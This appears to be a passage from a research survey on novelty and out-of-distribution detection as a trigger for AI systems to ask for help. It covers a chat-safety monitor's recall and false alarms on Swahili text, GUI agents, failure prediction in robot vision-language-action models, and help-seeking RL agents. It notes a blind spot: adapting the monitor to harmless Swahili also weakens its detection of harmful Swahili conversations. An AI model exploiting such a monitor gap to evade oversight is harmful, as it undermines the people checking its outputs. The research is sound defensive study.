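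The Mahalanobis distance worked better on the fine-tuned classifier's features than on the original pretrained model's when the features came from the last token of the conversation. Average recall was 44.8% with the classifier's features and 39.4% with the original model's. With features averaged over all tokens, recall was 39.3% for both models. The advantage appears at the last token probably because fine-tuning trains the classifier to make its judgement from that token.

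In earlier results, frozen features worked better on text from new sources, while fine-tuning tended to help with new classes from a familiar source. Three of the seven test sets here are closer to the second case, because they pair ordinary user messages with a new kind of bad response.

### Harmless novelty

The 1% false alarm rate applies only to conversations like those in the training data. When Feng and colleagues gave the monitor 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili, the version using the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%, the version using perplexity flagged 10.9%, and the classifier alone flagged none.

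If only 1% of harmless conversations were in an unfamiliar language that the monitor treated the way it treated Swahili, the overall false alarm rate would be 1.97%, almost twice the rate the operator chose.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's ID data reduced the false alarm rate on Swahili to 7.6% without lowering average recall on the seven kinds of failure. To see how so few conversations can have such a large effect, suppose 40,000 ID conversations have a standard deviation of 0.01 along some direction in feature space, and Swahili conversations lie 1 unit from the mean along it. Their squared Mahalanobis distance is $1/0.0001=10{,}000$. Adding 20 of them to the ID data raises the variance from 0.0001 to about 0.0006, which reduces the squared distance to about 1,700.

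This makes a false alarm easy to correct once someone has found its cause, but the operator has to handle each new kind of harmless novelty as it appears. The correction also makes the detector less sensitive to anything that differs from the ID data along the same direction, including harmful conversations in Swahili. Catching those would then depend more on the classifier. The benchmark doesn't test this because all its Swahili conversations are harmless.

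### Software agents that ask for help

*GEM* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies OOD detection to a software agent that operates phones, computers and web browsers by looking at the screen. The agent may need help when it receives an instruction it can't carry out, such as one that requires a missing app. Wu and colleagues first compared existing scores. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID inputs, a score based on the distance between features missed 32% to 49% of OOD inputs, depending on the type of device. A score based on the agent's confidence in its output missed 85% to 94%, so novelty was a better signal than uncertainty for deciding when the agent should ask for help.

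The paper's own method measures how far each input's features lie from the centre of the in-distribution data, then fits a mixture of Gaussians to those distances. It flags an input whose distance is unusual for every Gaussian in the mixture. When the agent used this score to decide when to ask a larger model in the cloud, the success rate of its individual steps improved by 9.40%.

That is direct evidence that novelty-triggered requests can be useful, but the figure alone doesn't show that the agent asked at the right moments. A stronger model might also have helped at randomly chosen steps. The detector's accuracy was 100% on several test sets, which suggests that the sets were easy to tell apart, perhaps by how the screens looked. Accuracy also depended heavily on the underlying model, ranging from 99.8% to 29% on smartphone data. Wu and colleagues observed that success rates tended to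 be higher for inputs farther from the centre, which is another reason not to treat distance as a measure of difficulty.

### Robots that may need to stop

Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, allow a closer comparison between novelty and uncertainty. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, tested two of these models, X-VLA and π0.5, on real robots after fine-tuning. They compared three signals:

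- The feature distance is a label-free Mahalanobis distance on the features from which the model computes its movements.
- The action spread measures how much 32 sampled plans for the same situation differ. It is a direct measure of the model's uncertainty.
- The plan inconsistency compares successive plans. The robot plans several movements, carries out the first few and plans again, so a confused model may abandon the rest of its previous plan.

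The table shows how well each signal predicted failure on three of the tasks. The figures are areas under the precision-recall curve, in percent, and higher is better. The last column combines feature distance with plan inconsistency.

| Task and model | Action spread | Feature distance | Plan inconsistency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, X-VLA | 82 | 83 | 92 | 86 |
| Blocks, π0.5 | 60 | 73 | 95 | 81 |
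| Drawer, X-VLA | 89 | 90 | 83 | 91 |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 31 | 69 | 62 | 68 |
| Cups, X-VLA | 89 | 78 | 97 | 93 |
| Cups, π0.5 | 41 | 58 | 60 | 63 |

Feature distance beat action spread in five of the six rows, though twice by only a point. Plan inconsistency beat feature distance in four. Whether robots should ask for help because of novelty or uncertainty therefore depends on how one measures uncertainty. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes measuring it another way, by making small changes to the model's weights and checking how much the resulting actions disagree.

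Combining the signals seems safer than choosing one, since the combination came first or second in every row. Seligmann and colleagues explain this by noting that an unfamiliar scene may cause no failure, and that a robot can fail through erratic planning when nothing looks unusual. Sampling 32 plans at every step was too slow for real-time control, so the researchers computed the action spread from recordings. Their tests measured how well the alarms predicted failure, but not whether a person could then have saved the task.

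Other designs separate detecting novelty from predicting failure. *VLA-Scope* (2026) uses one set of classifiers to detect and identify changes in the input, then passes the result to a separate failure predictor. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) gives the robot three options. It sends partly novel situations to a slower reasoning step and has the robot abstain only in more extreme ones, which could reduce unnecessary requests for help.

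Some systems already hand over control based on uncertainty alone. In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025), the robot returns control to the surgeon when the uncertainty of its predicted movements is significantly higher than in familiar conditions. The robot uses uncertainty to detect novelty, so uncertainty estimation and out-of-distribution detection overlap in practice.

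### Learning when to ask

Researchers have tested asking for help more directly in smaller agents trained for games and simulations. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), a game-playing agent asks a supervisor for help when its observation is too far from the centre of familiar observations in feature space. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert across 19 environments. The methods included novelty detection, reinforcement learning and asking at random.

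Their measure of success charges for help. At each step, the agent's net reward is

$$r_t=R(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\bar R$$

if the expert acts, and just $R(s_t,a_t)$ otherwise. Here $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $\bar R$ is the expert's average reward per step, and $\alpha$ is the price of help, between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=1$, an agent that always asks earns about zero. No method won consistently over a range of prices and environments, and all of them fell well short of the best possible policy.

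Danesh and colleagues also propose a way to choose between methods before the agent tries new tasks or works with the real expert. They train a deliberately weak copy of the agent on fewer tasks, then let it ask the full agent for help on the original training tasks. A method that works well in this test should also work well when the full agent asks the real expert for help. The test requires a rough estimate of how badly the full agent will perform on the new tasks, because the weak copy should perform about as badly on the original ones.
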